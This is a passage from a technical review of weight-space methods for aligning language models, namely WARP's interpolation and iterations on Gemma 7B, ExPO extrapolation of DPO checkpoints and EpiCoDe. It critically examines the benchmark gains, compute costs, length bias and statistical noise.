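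### Stepping back towards the start

The third use of averaging pulls the merged policy back:

θη = (1 − η)θinit + ηθmerged

With η = 0.3 and two perpendicular task vectors, each task vector gets a coefficient of 0.3 × 0.71 = 0.21. The coefficients sum to 0.42, so the next iteration starts less than halfway from θinit to the plain average, despite the extrapolation along the arc.

This is worthwhile because reward and KL change at different rates along the line. In the Gemma experiments, KL was almost proportional to η, while reward rose steeply at first and then flattened. In the first iteration, η = 0.3 therefore reduces KL to about 30% of the merged policy's value or slightly less, but keeps more than 30% of the reward gain.

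If KL grew with the square of the distance, as it does for very small changes to the weights, η = 0.3 would leave only 9% of it. KL instead grew nearly in proportion to the distance, which suggests that the merged policies had moved too far for that approximation to hold.

Ramé and colleagues give a partial proof that the step back towards θinit helps. If outputs are linear in the weights, the convexity of KL implies that a policy a fraction η of the way from θinit to the merged policy has at most a fraction η of the merged policy's KL. If reward is also concave along that path, every interpolated policy lies on or above the straight line between θinit and the merged policy on the reward-KL plot. They assume this concavity based on their measurements. A training run can also lie above that straight line, so the proof does not show that interpolating is better than stopping the run early.

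In WARP's experiments, interpolated policies had consistently higher reward at the same KL than the checkpoints from the two runs that produced them. The gain was much smaller with a single run instead of two merged ones. Training longer and then interpolating further back toward the SFT model also gave better results at low KL than training for fewer steps. A developer who wants a policy close to the SFT model may therefore do better to train past that point and interpolate back than to stop there.

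The best η depends on how many iterations will follow. Starting the second iteration from η = 0.5 gave a better front at high KL than starting from 0.3, but a worse one below a KL of about 65. η acts like the learning rate of an outer training loop in which each step is a whole iteration. Smaller steps eventually give a better result but need more iterations. Merging all four second-iteration runs, two from each starting point, gave a better front than merging either pair, but used twice the compute.

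The researchers also tried interpolating towards θ0 in the later iterations instead of towards the latest θinit. The fronts were similar.

### Five iterations on Gemma 7B

Ramé and colleagues carried out five iterations of the procedure, with two training runs in each. To save compute, they shortened the runs from 9,000 steps in the first iteration to 7,000 in the next two and 5,000 in the last two. The front improved with each iteration, but by less each time.

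The rewards in those fronts come from the same reward model that guided the training. It was the largest one available, so no stronger model could serve as an independent check, as one had for WARM. The researchers therefore also compared the policies' answers with those of other open models on held-out prompts.

In these comparisons, "slightly better" counts as 0.5, "better" as 1 and "much better" as 1.5, with negative values for worse answers and zero for ties. The opponents in the table are Mistral 7B v2, which is about the same size as Gemma 7B, and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. The step totals include both runs of every iteration so far.

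| Policy | Total policy steps | Score against Mistral 7B v2 | Score against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run with a moving-average reference | 9,000 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, iteration 1 | 18,000 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, iteration 2 | 32,000 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, iteration 3 | 46,000 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, iteration 4 | 56,000 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, iteration 5 | 66,000 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

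Against Mixtral, the score rose from 0.07 for the single run to 0.18, a total gain of about a fifth of a "slightly better" verdict per prompt. More than half of that gain came from the first iteration. After the third, the scores stopped rising even though the front of reward against KL was still improving. This may be because the later gains in reward came from exploiting the reward model. The published scores have no error bars, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between iterations mean little.

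Longer answers may account for some of the gain. Answers got longer as KL grew, and at the same KL they were longer in the third iteration than in the first. Ramé and colleagues trained one more policy with a penalty of 0.0005 per unit of length, which made its answers significantly shorter. Merging it with a policy trained without the penalty reduced the length bias and also improved the front. This merge resembles a rewarded soup, since the two policies had different rewards, and the improvement suggests that changing only the order of the prompts leaves some useful diversity unexplored. The side-by-side scores come from policies trained without the length penalty.

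The researchers also ran the third-iteration policy on standard benchmarks, without giving it worked examples:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemma 7B 1.1 | WARP, iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | short programs | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval | short programs | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| MMLU | exam questions | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 25.6 | 31.0 |
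| Big-Bench Hard | mixed reasoning | 53.1 | 58.8 |

WARP scored higher than Gemma 1.1 on all six benchmarks, and by 11.2 points on GSM8K. But Gemma 1.1 is a separately released model, so it isn't a control that differs from WARP only in merging. A fair test would include the SFT model WARP started from and the single run with the same reward model, but the published benchmarks include neither. The single run scored almost the same as Gemma 1.1 in the side-by-side comparisons (0.07 and 0.08 against Mixtral), so the two are similar in conversation, though their benchmark scores could still be quite different.

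### Forty-six thousand steps against nine thousand

The third iteration had the best scores. Reaching it took 46,000 policy steps, with two runs of 9,000 steps in the first iteration and two of 7,000 in each of the next two. The single run took 9,000 steps. At 128 answers per step, that is about 5.9 million sampled answers, compared with 1.2 million for the single run. With enough hardware, the two runs in each iteration can proceed in parallel, which cuts the wait to the time needed for 23,000 steps but doesn't reduce the total compute.

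WARP therefore produces a better policy through more training, unlike a method that replaces training steps with arithmetic on the weights. Ramé and colleagues present the additional training as an advantage because it lets developers use more compute to improve alignment. That argument depends on WARP using the compute better than a longer run would, and they did not test this by training a single policy for 18,000 or 46,000 steps.

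The closest test in the appendices interpolated the weights from one 9,000-step run towards their starting values. This did worse than merging two such runs and then interpolating, but the two runs together used twice as many steps. A comparison with the same number of steps would have trained the single run for 18,000.

It might have kept improving, since longer runs gave better fronts up to 9,000 steps, the longest length tested, and a moving reference does not hold the policy at a fixed distance from θ0. But continuing could equally have led to reward hacking, as in the over-optimisation curves of Gao and colleagues. By the third iteration, each policy builds on 23,000 sequential training steps, even if the steps back undid part of that movement, so the improvement could come from longer training, merging or both.

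Google, which developed WARP, has continued to use it. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that the reinforcement-learning stage for those models relied on "improved versions" of WARP, WARM and BOND, a method that trains a policy to imitate best-of-N sampling. The rewards came from sources including averaged reward models trained on human feedback, tests that run the model's code, and checks for correct answers to mathematics problems. The report's description of the training does not explain what Google changed in WARP or how much WARP contributed. Google's continued use suggests that its engineers found WARP useful, but it doesn't show how merging compares with longer training.

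### Interpolation towards the start as a method of its own

The step back towards θinit needs only one trained policy and its starting point, so a developer can use it without the rest of WARP. It comes from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), which introduced it as WiSE-FT for image classifiers such as CLIP. Fine-tuning on a particular dataset makes a classifier more accurate on similar images but less robust to other kinds. Accuracy stayed high along the line between the original and fine-tuned weights, so a model partway along could keep much of the original's robustness and the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

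Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, applied the idea to preference training. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations to produce θ0, then trained θ0 to be helpful and harmless by repeatedly sampling several answers to each prompt and fine-tuning on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse. Common-sense question answering first improved and then declined.

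Interpolating between θ0 and the final policy recovered some of these abilities at the cost of some reward. Lin and colleagues compared that exchange with the results of other methods:

- stopping the training early
- penalising the distance between the weights and θ0
- training only low-rank additions to the weights
- penalising differences between the outputs of the policy and those of θ0

At almost every level of reward, interpolation preserved more of the other abilities than these alternatives. Separate experiments with PPO led to a similar conclusion about the usual KL penalty. Mixing pre-training data back into the training, even with up to four times as much of it as preference data, did worse than interpolation on two of the three groups of benchmarks.

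Interpolating back towards θ0 and stopping early both give a policy between θ0 and the end of the run, but early stopping takes fewer training steps. However, the policy that was trained to the end and then interpolated back lost less ability for the same reward. The Gemma runs showed the same pattern, with KL in place of benchmark losses. Interpolation is therefore useful here for improving the tradeoff after a run has gone further than the developer wants, but it doesn't save training.

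Using a different η for different parts of the network can work better than using a single one throughout. Lin and colleagues found that averaging only the lower layers improved both reward and the other abilities, perhaps because conversation and reading rely on many of the same low-level features. They therefore divided the network into blocks and gave each its own mixing ratio, chosen to raise the reward without increasing the overall loss of ability. This improved the front further, including on Mistral 7B and with DPO, but it requires searching for the ratios.

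Stepping back can also make later training more productive, which is its main purpose in WARP. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, tested this between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They measured Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions to a problem is correct. A model that solves a problem with probability p has a Pass@k of 1 − (1 − p)^k on it.

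Two models can have the same Pass@1 and very different Pass@4. A model that always solves one of two problems and never solves the other averages 50% on both measures, while a model that solves each problem half the time averages 50% on Pass@1 and 94% on Pass@4. Long supervised training moved models towards the first kind. On school mathematics, Pass@1 kept rising, while Pass@k for larger k peaked early and fell, because the models had settled on a single line of reasoning for each problem.

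Dang and colleagues averaged the latest checkpoint equally with one saved after the first of ten epochs. For Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, the average kept or improved the latest checkpoint's Pass@1 and recovered almost all of the lost Pass@k. GRPO training that started from the average then reached a higher Pass@1 with less data than training that started from the last checkpoint. Starting from an early checkpoint with the best Pass@4 worked better than starting from the last one, but worse than starting from the average.

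One reason, according to their theory, is that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty ends up using only one strategy in a simplified problem where several are equally good. With a penalty towards the starting policy, it keeps the good strategies in their original proportions but cannot add variety. WARP's moving reference soon retains little of the starting policy, so it probably protects variety less well. Ramé and colleagues found that a policy's answers to the same prompt became more alike as KL grew. Moving back to a lower KL before each new iteration would restore some of that variety.

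These experiments averaged supervised checkpoints of small models, so they support the step back only indirectly. They do show that averaging checkpoints the developer already had reduced later training, whereas WARP's own results combine the step back with several additional runs.

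## Extrapolating past a partly trained DPO checkpoint

ExPO, short for model extrapolation, moves a policy further from the SFT checkpoint than training took it, whereas WARP moves the policy back towards its starting point. If extrapolation works on a run that stopped early, arithmetic on the weights can replace the missing training steps. Zheng and colleagues, who presented ExPO at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2025, report that a DPO model trained for 20% of the usual steps did better after extrapolation than the fully trained model.

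### A search over one number

ExPO needs the SFT checkpoint θ0, a model θ1 whose preference training started from θ0, and a reward model. The procedure is:

1. Subtract θ0 from θ1, weight by weight, to get the task vector Δθ.
2. Pick several values of α and build the model θ1 + αΔθ for each.
3. Have each of these models answer the same 1,000 development prompts.
4. Score the answers with the reward model and keep the α with the highest average.

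In the two-weight example from the start, where θ0 = (1.0, 2.0) and θ1 = (1.4, 2.2), an α of 2.5 gives (2.4, 2.7).

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, the first version of the same paper, derive the formula by working backwards. They suppose that θ1 lies on the line between θ0 and some better model θ2 that nobody has trained:

θ1 = (1 − γ)θ0 + γθ2

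Solving for θ2 gives θ1 + αΔθ, with α = 1/γ − 1. Choosing α therefore means guessing γ, the fraction of the distance that training has already covered. An α of 2.5 corresponds to a γ of 29%. The first-order argument doesn't determine γ, so the developer has to search for α.

Nearly all the compute goes to generating and scoring answers rather than to the subtraction. One GPU with 24 GB of memory is enough for a 7-billion-parameter model. Zheng and colleagues needed four A100 GPUs with 80 GB each to train a model of that size with DPO.

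### Runs of 24 to 478 steps

The controlled experiment used Hugging Face's 478-step recipe for zephyr-7b-dpo, with β at 0.01. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts and answers with preference labels from GPT-4. The published zephyr-7b-dpo was the fully trained model. Zheng and colleagues trained shorter versions from the same SFT checkpoint and searched for the best α for each one. The 5% run appears in the 2024 version.

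| Share of full run | Approximate steps | Best α | LC win rate before | LC win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 25 | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 48 | 8.0 | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 96 | 2.5 | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 191 | 0.5 | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 478 | 0.3 | 17.3% | 20.2% |

The SFT model's LC win rate is 8.7%, so 24 steps of DPO had barely changed it. Yet multiplying the task vector from those 24 steps by 26 produced a model with 70% of the full run's gain. DPO apparently moves the weights in a useful direction long before the model's answers improve much.

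After extrapolation, only the 20% checkpoint scored higher than the unextrapolated full run. The 10% and 40% checkpoints scored no more than a point lower than the full run, so a developer who had picked either length would have got a slightly worse model with less compute.

The dip at 40% is hard to explain. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned shortcuts from the data, above all that longer answers are rated higher (here by GPT-4 rather than people). Preferred answers in the training set average 319 tokens and rejected ones 277, and extrapolating the 40% checkpoint made its answers much longer even at small α. But the full run used more of the same data, so it should have learned the shortcut at least as well, and it still reached 20.2% after extrapolation. Ordinary variation between training runs could explain the dip just as well.

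### How far the short runs had travelled

In the toy model of shortfall, the best extrapolation strength is α = (1 − a)/a, where a is the fraction of the distance to the optimum that training has covered. If the full run ends exactly at the optimum and distance grows in proportion to steps, a is the fraction of the full run's steps completed.

| Share of full run | Toy model's α | Values tried | Best α | Implied fraction covered, γ |
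|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 5, 10, 20, 25, 30 | 25 | 4% |
| 10% | 9 | 2, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 20% | 4 | 1, 2, 2.5, 3 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 100% | 0 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.3 | 77% |

The best α falls as training goes on, as it should, and at 10% of the steps it nearly matches the toy model. The toy model's values of 4 at 20% and 1.5 at 40% are much too large. Zheng and colleagues did not try those values, but at 20% an α of 3 scored worse than 2.5, and at 40% an α of 0.6 scored worse than 0.5. The full run did best with an α of 0.3, so it had not reached the best point on its own line, at least by the reward model's scores. Allowing for that makes the mismatch larger. If the full run's 478 steps cover 77% of the distance to that point and every step covers the same amount, the 20% run should have needed an α of 5.5.

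Training may simply change the model faster at the start. Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-full*, the model card for the full run, includes a log that fits this explanation. The log records the margin on held-out pairs, which is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. It measures how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, relative to the SFT model and scaled by β. The margin starts at zero because the two models start out identical. It reached 0.47 by step 100 and 0.84 by step 200, and ended at 1.00, so about a fifth of the steps produced almost half of the final margin.

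The other likely reason is that the best weights lie off the line. As in the toy model, random error and uneven progress across directions both lower the best α, so γ overstates how much of the useful distance the short runs covered.

### A small complete run or an interrupted long one

The 2025 abstract calls the starting model "partially-trained", but it apparently came from a complete short run rather than a long run stopped after a fifth of its steps. According to the 2024 version, Zheng and colleagues trained separate models on subsets of the preference data, each for one epoch with a cosine learning-rate schedule. The learning rate rises from zero during the first tenth of the run and then falls back to zero along a cosine curve. For the 20% subset, that means about 10 steps of rising and 86 of falling. The win rates are the same in both versions, so these are presumably the same models.

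The distinction affects how far the weights move. The sum of the learning rates over all steps roughly measures how far they can move under a given schedule. The table gives this sum, calculated from the shape of the schedule, as a share of the full run's total.

| Share of steps completed | Run with its own short schedule | Full-length run, interrupted | Learning rate at the interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
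| 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% of peak |
| 20% | 20% | 30% | 97% of peak |
| 40% | 40% | 65% | 75% of peak |

A checkpoint taken 20% of the way through a long run has therefore moved about 1.5 times as far as the final checkpoint of a run 20% as long. In the toy model, its best α would be about 2.4 instead of 4. Its weights would also be noisier, because the learning rate is still at 97% of its peak and each batch keeps shifting them, whereas a schedule that falls to zero lets those fluctuations die down. Extrapolating with an α of 2.5 multiplies any remaining noise by 3.5.

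Anyone repeating the result should probably plan a short run from the beginning rather than assume that a checkpoint from the middle of a long run will respond the same way. However, the fractions implied by the best α (11%, 29% and 67%) are closer to the figures for interrupted runs than to those for short schedules. This may be chance, given how few values of α were tried, but it leaves some doubt about how Zheng and colleagues produced the checkpoints.

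### More epochs or a higher learning rate

A higher learning rate also moves the weights further in the same number of steps, so extrapolation might just compensate for a learning rate that was too low. If so, a developer could raise the learning rate instead. Zheng and colleagues tested this by training on the same 20% of the data with more epochs or higher learning rates and scoring the resulting models on the development prompts.

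| Model | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 20% of the data, original recipe | 4.37 |
| 20% of the data, two epochs | 4.93 |
| 20% of the data, higher learning rates | 5.20 to 5.33 |
| All the data, original recipe | 5.66 |
| 20% of the data, original recipe, then ExPO | 6.08 |

The learning rate that scored 5.33 was four times the original. ExPO scaled the weight change by a similar factor, 3.5, but the higher learning rate raised the reward by only 0.96, compared with 1.71 for ExPO. The scores at the higher rates are so close together that a finer search over the learning rate alone would probably not have gained the remaining 0.75.

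This is the best evidence that extrapolation does something different from training harder on the same data. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. When they extrapolated the models trained for more epochs or at higher learning rates, the answers got longer at small α with little gain in reward, and the highest reward stayed below 6.08. They infer that the extra training had heavily biased the task vector toward longer answers.

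The DPO loss suggests a more specific explanation, though nobody has tested it here. The loss scales each pair's gradient by a factor proportional to σ(−m), where m is the pair's margin. At the start, every pair has a margin of zero and σ(−m) is 0.5. It falls to 0.27 for a pair whose margin reaches 1, but is 0.73 for a pair that the model still ranks the wrong way round, with a margin of −1. Later updates therefore depend more on the pairs that the model gets wrong, some of which have bad labels. Extrapolation continues in the direction shared by the early updates, when all the pairs counted about equally.

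The comparison covers only epochs and learning rates. It holds the data fixed but not the compute, since two epochs take twice as long as one, while a higher learning rate adds no time. The comparison also relies on the score that ExPO optimises when choosing α, and that score predicts the win rate only loosely.

### Three GPU-hours instead of twelve

The 20% run and the search for α together take about 3 GPU-hours, compared with 12 for the full run, so the method saves roughly three quarters of the computation. The search takes little computation because it only involves generating text. Testing four values of α on 1,000 prompts requires 4,000 answers, or about two million tokens at the lengths these models produce.

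The figure of 3 GPU-hours applies only if the developer already knows to stop at 20%. Zheng and colleagues found this stopping point by trying several lengths. Separate runs to 10%, 20% and 40% take about 8.4 GPU-hours in total, and three searches at about half a GPU-hour each bring that to nearly 10, not far below the full run. A developer could instead save checkpoints from a single run, but these would come from the middle of its learning-rate schedule.

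The estimate of ExPO's savings also leaves out the training of the reward model. Zheng and colleagues used RM-Mistral-7B, which anyone can download. Its developer, weqweasdas, reports in *RM-Mistral-7B* that the training data included 267,416 pairs from UltraFeedback, 109,526 from SHP, 21,576 from HelpSteer and part of a fourth dataset. That is more than six times as many pairs as the full DPO run used. Developers of general chat models can use this reward model without repeating that training. A hospital or a law firm that wanted to align a model with its own experts' preferences would probably find no suitable reward model to download, and training one would cancel out everything ExPO had saved.

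Training on 20% of UltraFeedback also reduces the number of preference labels needed from 61,000 to about 12,000, which would be a substantial saving if people had to provide them. But the reward model that picks α was trained on a far larger set.

### What the reward model contributes

The full DPO run in this experiment followed a fixed recipe, while each ExPO model was the highest-scoring of several candidates under a reward model. That extra information alone could give ExPO an advantage, even if extrapolation itself did not help.

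Zheng and colleagues addressed a version of this objection in 2024. They noted that a reader might object to ExPO using the 1,000 development examples to choose α when the baselines don't use them. They therefore trained each baseline further on the development pairs, including the preference labels, and compared the rewards on the same prompts.

| Share of full run | Original reward | After training on development pairs | After ExPO |
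|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.13 | 3.33 | 4.79 |
| 10% | 3.59 | 3.73 | 5.82 |
| 20% | 4.37 | 4.46 | 6.08 |
| 40% | 5.30 | 5.33 | 5.80 |
| 100% | 5.66 | 5.64 | 5.81 |

The extra training hardly helped, but nobody would expect it to, since a thousand pairs at 128 per step make only about eight steps. This reply shows that the development data itself is of little value. It doesn't address the reward model, which supplies the additional information.

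Picking one of four values of α passes at most two bits from the reward model to the policy and can't teach it anything about particular prompts. But the reward model was trained on a lot of relevant data. Each UltraFeedback prompt supplied at most six of its training pairs, so the pairs from UltraFeedback must cover at least 44,000 prompts, whereas the 20% run trained on about 12,000. *RM-Mistral-7B* also does not mention leaving out the development prompts. Zheng and colleagues point out that the reward model was not used to label the data or train the policies, which they say reduces the risk of reward hacking. It probably does. But GPT-4's labels shaped the DPO data and much of the reward model's data, so a search guided by this reward model tends to find models that GPT-4 rates highly, and the AlpacaEval judge is a later version of GPT-4.

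Reward doesn't predict LC win rate very accurately. After extrapolation, the 10% checkpoint had a higher reward than the unextrapolated full run, 5.82 against 5.66, but a lower LC win rate, 16.3% against 17.3%. The same was true of the 40% checkpoint. The extrapolated versions of the 10% checkpoint and the full run had nearly equal rewards, 5.82 and 5.81, but their LC win rates differed by almost four points. A reward advantage of a few tenths may therefore bring no improvement in LC win rate.

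The fairest published comparison for the 20% run with ExPO is the full run after its own search for α, because that model also benefited from the reward model. The full run scored 20.2%, and the 20% run with ExPO scored 21.3%. The short run therefore looks about as good as the long one, not better, and the case for ExPO is that it gets a similar result with a quarter of the compute. Zheng and colleagues could also have tuned the baseline without extrapolation, by letting the reward model choose among several learning rates, values of β or saved checkpoints of the full run. The first two options would have taken extra training runs, but choosing among saved checkpoints takes only the same generating and scoring of answers as a search over α.

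### Answers nearly twice as long

Extrapolation raised the average length of the 20% model's answers from 294 to 567 tokens, well above the 319-token average of the preferred answers in the training data. Zheng and colleagues found that the highest rewards on the development prompts usually came with answers of 500 to 600 tokens, whichever checkpoint they extrapolated from.

Longer answers may be better, since a chat model may still be too terse after 24 or 96 steps of DPO. The reward model clearly scored them higher. But AlpacaEval's judge also rates longer answers higher. Before the length correction, the 20% model with ExPO had a win rate of 22.7% and the full DPO model 14.7%. The correction cuts this lead from 8.0 points to 4.0.

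Length probably still accounts for some of those four points, since changing only the requested length can move a model's LC win rate by six points. One control, which needs no training, would be to ask the full DPO model for answers of about 567 tokens and rerun the benchmark. Without it, it's hard to say how much of ExPO's advantage over the full run could have come from adding a length instruction to the prompt.

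### How much of the gap could be noise

Zheng and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results. They sampled the AlpacaEval answers with one random seed, 42, and report one result for each run length.

The number of prompts sets a rough scale for the error. If a model has a true win rate p, the standard error of its measured rate over 805 prompts is at most

√(p(1 − p)/805)

This comes to 1.3 points at a win rate of 17.3% and 1.4 points at 21.3%. For two models whose errors are independent, the errors combine to about 2 points. Applied to the main comparisons, the formula gives:

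| Comparison | Gap in LC win rate | Rough standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% run, before and after ExPO | 8.4 | 1.9 |
| 20% run with ExPO, against full run | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 20% run with ExPO, against full run with ExPO | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 20% run with ExPO, against 40% run with ExPO | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| full run, before and after ExPO | 2.9 | 1.9 |

This probably overstates the error from the choice of prompts. The judge often gives a probability between 0 and 1 instead of a win or loss, and both models answer the same prompts, so some of the variation between prompts cancels when they are compared. The formula also treats the LC win rate as a simple average, although it comes from a regression.

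Extrapolation almost certainly improved the 20% checkpoint. The extrapolated checkpoint leads the full run without extrapolation by about two standard errors, which is usually considered borderline. Some of that lead may also be luck, because the 20% run was the best of four short runs. These results don't show a clear difference between the extrapolated checkpoint and the extrapolated full run.

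These figures do not include the variation between training runs. Training on a different subset of the data, or in a different order, would have given a different task vector, and extrapolating with an α of 2.5 multiplies any such difference by 3.5. The drop from 21.3% to 16.6% between the 20% and 40% runs, followed by a rise to 20.2%, may indicate how large this variation is. Repeating the 20% run five times on different subsets would test this and take about 12.5 GPU-hours, roughly the same as training the full model once.

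## Extrapolating finished models and reinforcement-learning runs

A developer can also apply ExPO to a model that has finished training. Zheng and colleagues tried this on twelve publicly available chat models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. They only had to search for α, and tried five values from 0.1 to 0.5. Trying each value on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about five minutes on one A100.

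Many developers publish the final model without its SFT checkpoint, so Zheng and colleagues had to leave out Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen.

### Twelve released models

The twelve models had three kinds of preference training. Offline DPO uses a fixed set of answer pairs. Iterative DPO stops between rounds to sample new answers from the current policy and label them. Online RLHF samples new answers throughout training.

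| Model | Preference training | Chosen α | LC win rate before | LC gain | Raw gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zephyr-7b-alpha | offline DPO | 0.3 | 10.0% | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| zephyr-7b-beta | offline DPO | 0.1 | 13.2% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| tulu-2-dpo-7b | offline DPO | 0.5 | 10.2% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| tulu-2-dpo-13b | offline DPO | 0.5 | 15.5% | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| tulu-2-dpo-70b | offline DPO | 0.5 | 21.2% | 4.5 | 7.6 |
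| snorkel-7b | iterative DPO | 0.3 | 24.0% | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| llama3-8b-iter | iterative DPO | 0.3 | 36.0% | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| starling-7b-alpha | online RLHF | 0.2 | 18.3% | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| starling-7b-beta | online RLHF | 0.5 | 25.8% | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| internlm2-1.8b | online RLHF | 0.5 | 4.0% | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| internlm2-7b | online RLHF | 0.5 | 18.3% | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| internlm2-20b | online RLHF | 0.5 | 24.9% | 2.4 | 10.1 |

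The LC win rate rose for all twelve models, by 2.1 points on average. Sampling error is one or two points, so most of these gains mean little individually, but together they are more convincing. If extrapolation had no effect and the models were independent, all twelve would improve only about once in 4,000 tries. The models are not fully independent, since several come from the same family, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

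Raw win rates rose by 4.4 points on average, about twice as much as LC win rates, so longer answers probably explain much of the improvement. The gap was widest for online RLHF, where raw win rates rose by an average of 5.1 points and LC win rates by 1.8. The average gains were 3.9 and 2.5 points for offline DPO, and 3.8 and 2.1 for iterative DPO. RLHF may have pushed these models harder towards long answers, which extrapolation then exaggerated. This pattern is tentative because each group has at most five models, with large differences between them.

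The gains grew with model size among the Tulu models, from 1.5 points at 7 billion parameters to 4.5 at 70 billion, but the InternLM2 models showed no clear trend.

For seven of the twelve models, the best α was 0.5, the largest value tried, so a larger α might have scored higher.

The effect on MT-Bench is smaller. Seven models gained less than a tenth of a point, too little to mean much. In the 2024 version of the paper, the largest gain was 0.66, for internlm2-7b. The 2025 version corrects that model's pre-extrapolation score, and the largest gain is now 0.37, for llama3-8b-iter.

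The two versions also differ on side effects. The 2024 version reports that extrapolation slightly raised the models' overall scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. The 2025 version states that ExPO can increase the alignment tax, though usually by less for these finished models than for the partly trained ones.

### Other preference algorithms

The 2025 version adds models trained from Mistral and Llama 3 SFT checkpoints with seven other algorithms: SimPO, IPO, KTO, RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and R-DPO. Their training objectives differ widely. SimPO ranks answers by their average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error, so training aims for a fixed margin between the answers instead of an ever larger one. KTO trains on single answers labelled good or bad. R-DPO is a version of DPO that penalises length.

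Extrapolation mostly gave these models small gains, and the Mistral model trained with KTO gained nothing, so a developer can't assume that it will improve a finished model. But searching for α takes so little compute that even a modest chance of a gain may justify it.

### Were the models undertrained?

Zheng and colleagues concluded in 2024 that most open models had not been trained optimally for human preferences. This is a broader claim than that the models were undertrained, because more training steps would not remove one of the two causes they suggest, the KL penalty. The other is that the reward signal is sparse and noisy, because it reaches the policy only through labels or scores on sampled text.

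If a run has converged under too strong a penalty, more training at the same β would change little, but extrapolation could still help by approximating a weaker penalty. By the earlier KL derivation, an α of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty one third weaker, and an α of 0.1 to one about 9% weaker. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* found that weakening the penalty generally raised AlpacaEval scores, up to a point. The gains on the twelve models could therefore mean that their developers chose a cautiously high β, perhaps on purpose, to protect other abilities.

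The small gains with other algorithms partly fit this explanation, because SimPO has no reference model and therefore no such penalty to weaken. But the gains could also be small because the developers tuned those runs well. If a model is undertrained, more steps at the same β should raise its score and reduce what extrapolation can add, whereas if the penalty is the limit, only retraining with a smaller β should do so. Zheng and colleagues ran neither test on the twelve released models.

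Another possible explanation is that extrapolation made the answers suit the judge better without making them better for people. As in the partial-training experiment, both the search for α and the benchmarks depend on GPT-4's preferences. The large gap between raw and LC gains supports this explanation for at least some of the improvement. A blind comparison by people, with answers of similar length, would test this better than another automatic benchmark.

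The results show that extrapolating slightly beyond a finished chat model's weights often raises its AlpacaEval score. None of the twelve models was also trained further for comparison, so the results don't show how many training steps would give the same gain.

### Extrapolation with contrastive decoding

Zheng and colleagues left two refinements to later work, a separate α for each part of the network and a way to choose α without an outside reward model. They also cite *Extrapolation Merging* (2025), which combines extrapolation with model merging. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoDe*, avoid the reward model by choosing α on labelled validation questions. Their method is meant for supervised fine-tuning on small datasets, where the model may still be undertrained at the end:

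1. Fine-tune a chat model on the task for two epochs and save it after each.
2. Extrapolate from the first checkpoint through the second, to θ2 + α(θ2 − θ1).
3. When generating an answer, run both the extrapolated model and the second checkpoint. Add λ times the difference between their logits to the extrapolated model's logits.

The last step is contrastive decoding. It favours tokens that score higher under the stronger model than under the weaker one, on the assumption that the models' shared mistakes will cancel. To avoid promoting nonsense, it considers only tokens that already score highly under the stronger model.

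Tao and colleagues tested four models on Chinese legal questions, school mathematics and logic puzzles, with 7,000 to 18,000 training examples per task. They repeated every run with ten random seeds, far more than most studies of extrapolation use. The table gives average accuracy over the three tasks and the gain in points from each method. "Contrastive decoding" on its own compares the second checkpoint with the first.

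| Model | After two epochs | Weight extrapolation | Contrastive decoding | EpiCoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.76 | +0.72 | +0.45 | +1.03 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 52.17 | +0.95 | +0.45 | +1.31 |
| Qwen2 7B | 64.27 | +0.68 | +1.05 | +1.41 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.68 | +1.09 | +3.03 | +3.85 |

Weight extrapolation improved 102 of the 120 runs, and EpiCoDe improved 117. Llama 3.2 gained the most. It was trained on the least Chinese text, so it probably had the most left to learn. On the legal questions, the other three models gained most from extrapolation where their answers were longest, by 1.0 to 1.7 points, and almost nothing where they were shortest.

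Contrastive decoding between the two checkpoints has the same form as the logit mixture of Liu and colleagues with λ above 1. The middle columns therefore compare weight extrapolation with logit extrapolation for the same pair of checkpoints. Weight extrapolation did better for two of the models and logit extrapolation did better for the other two, so neither method is clearly better here.

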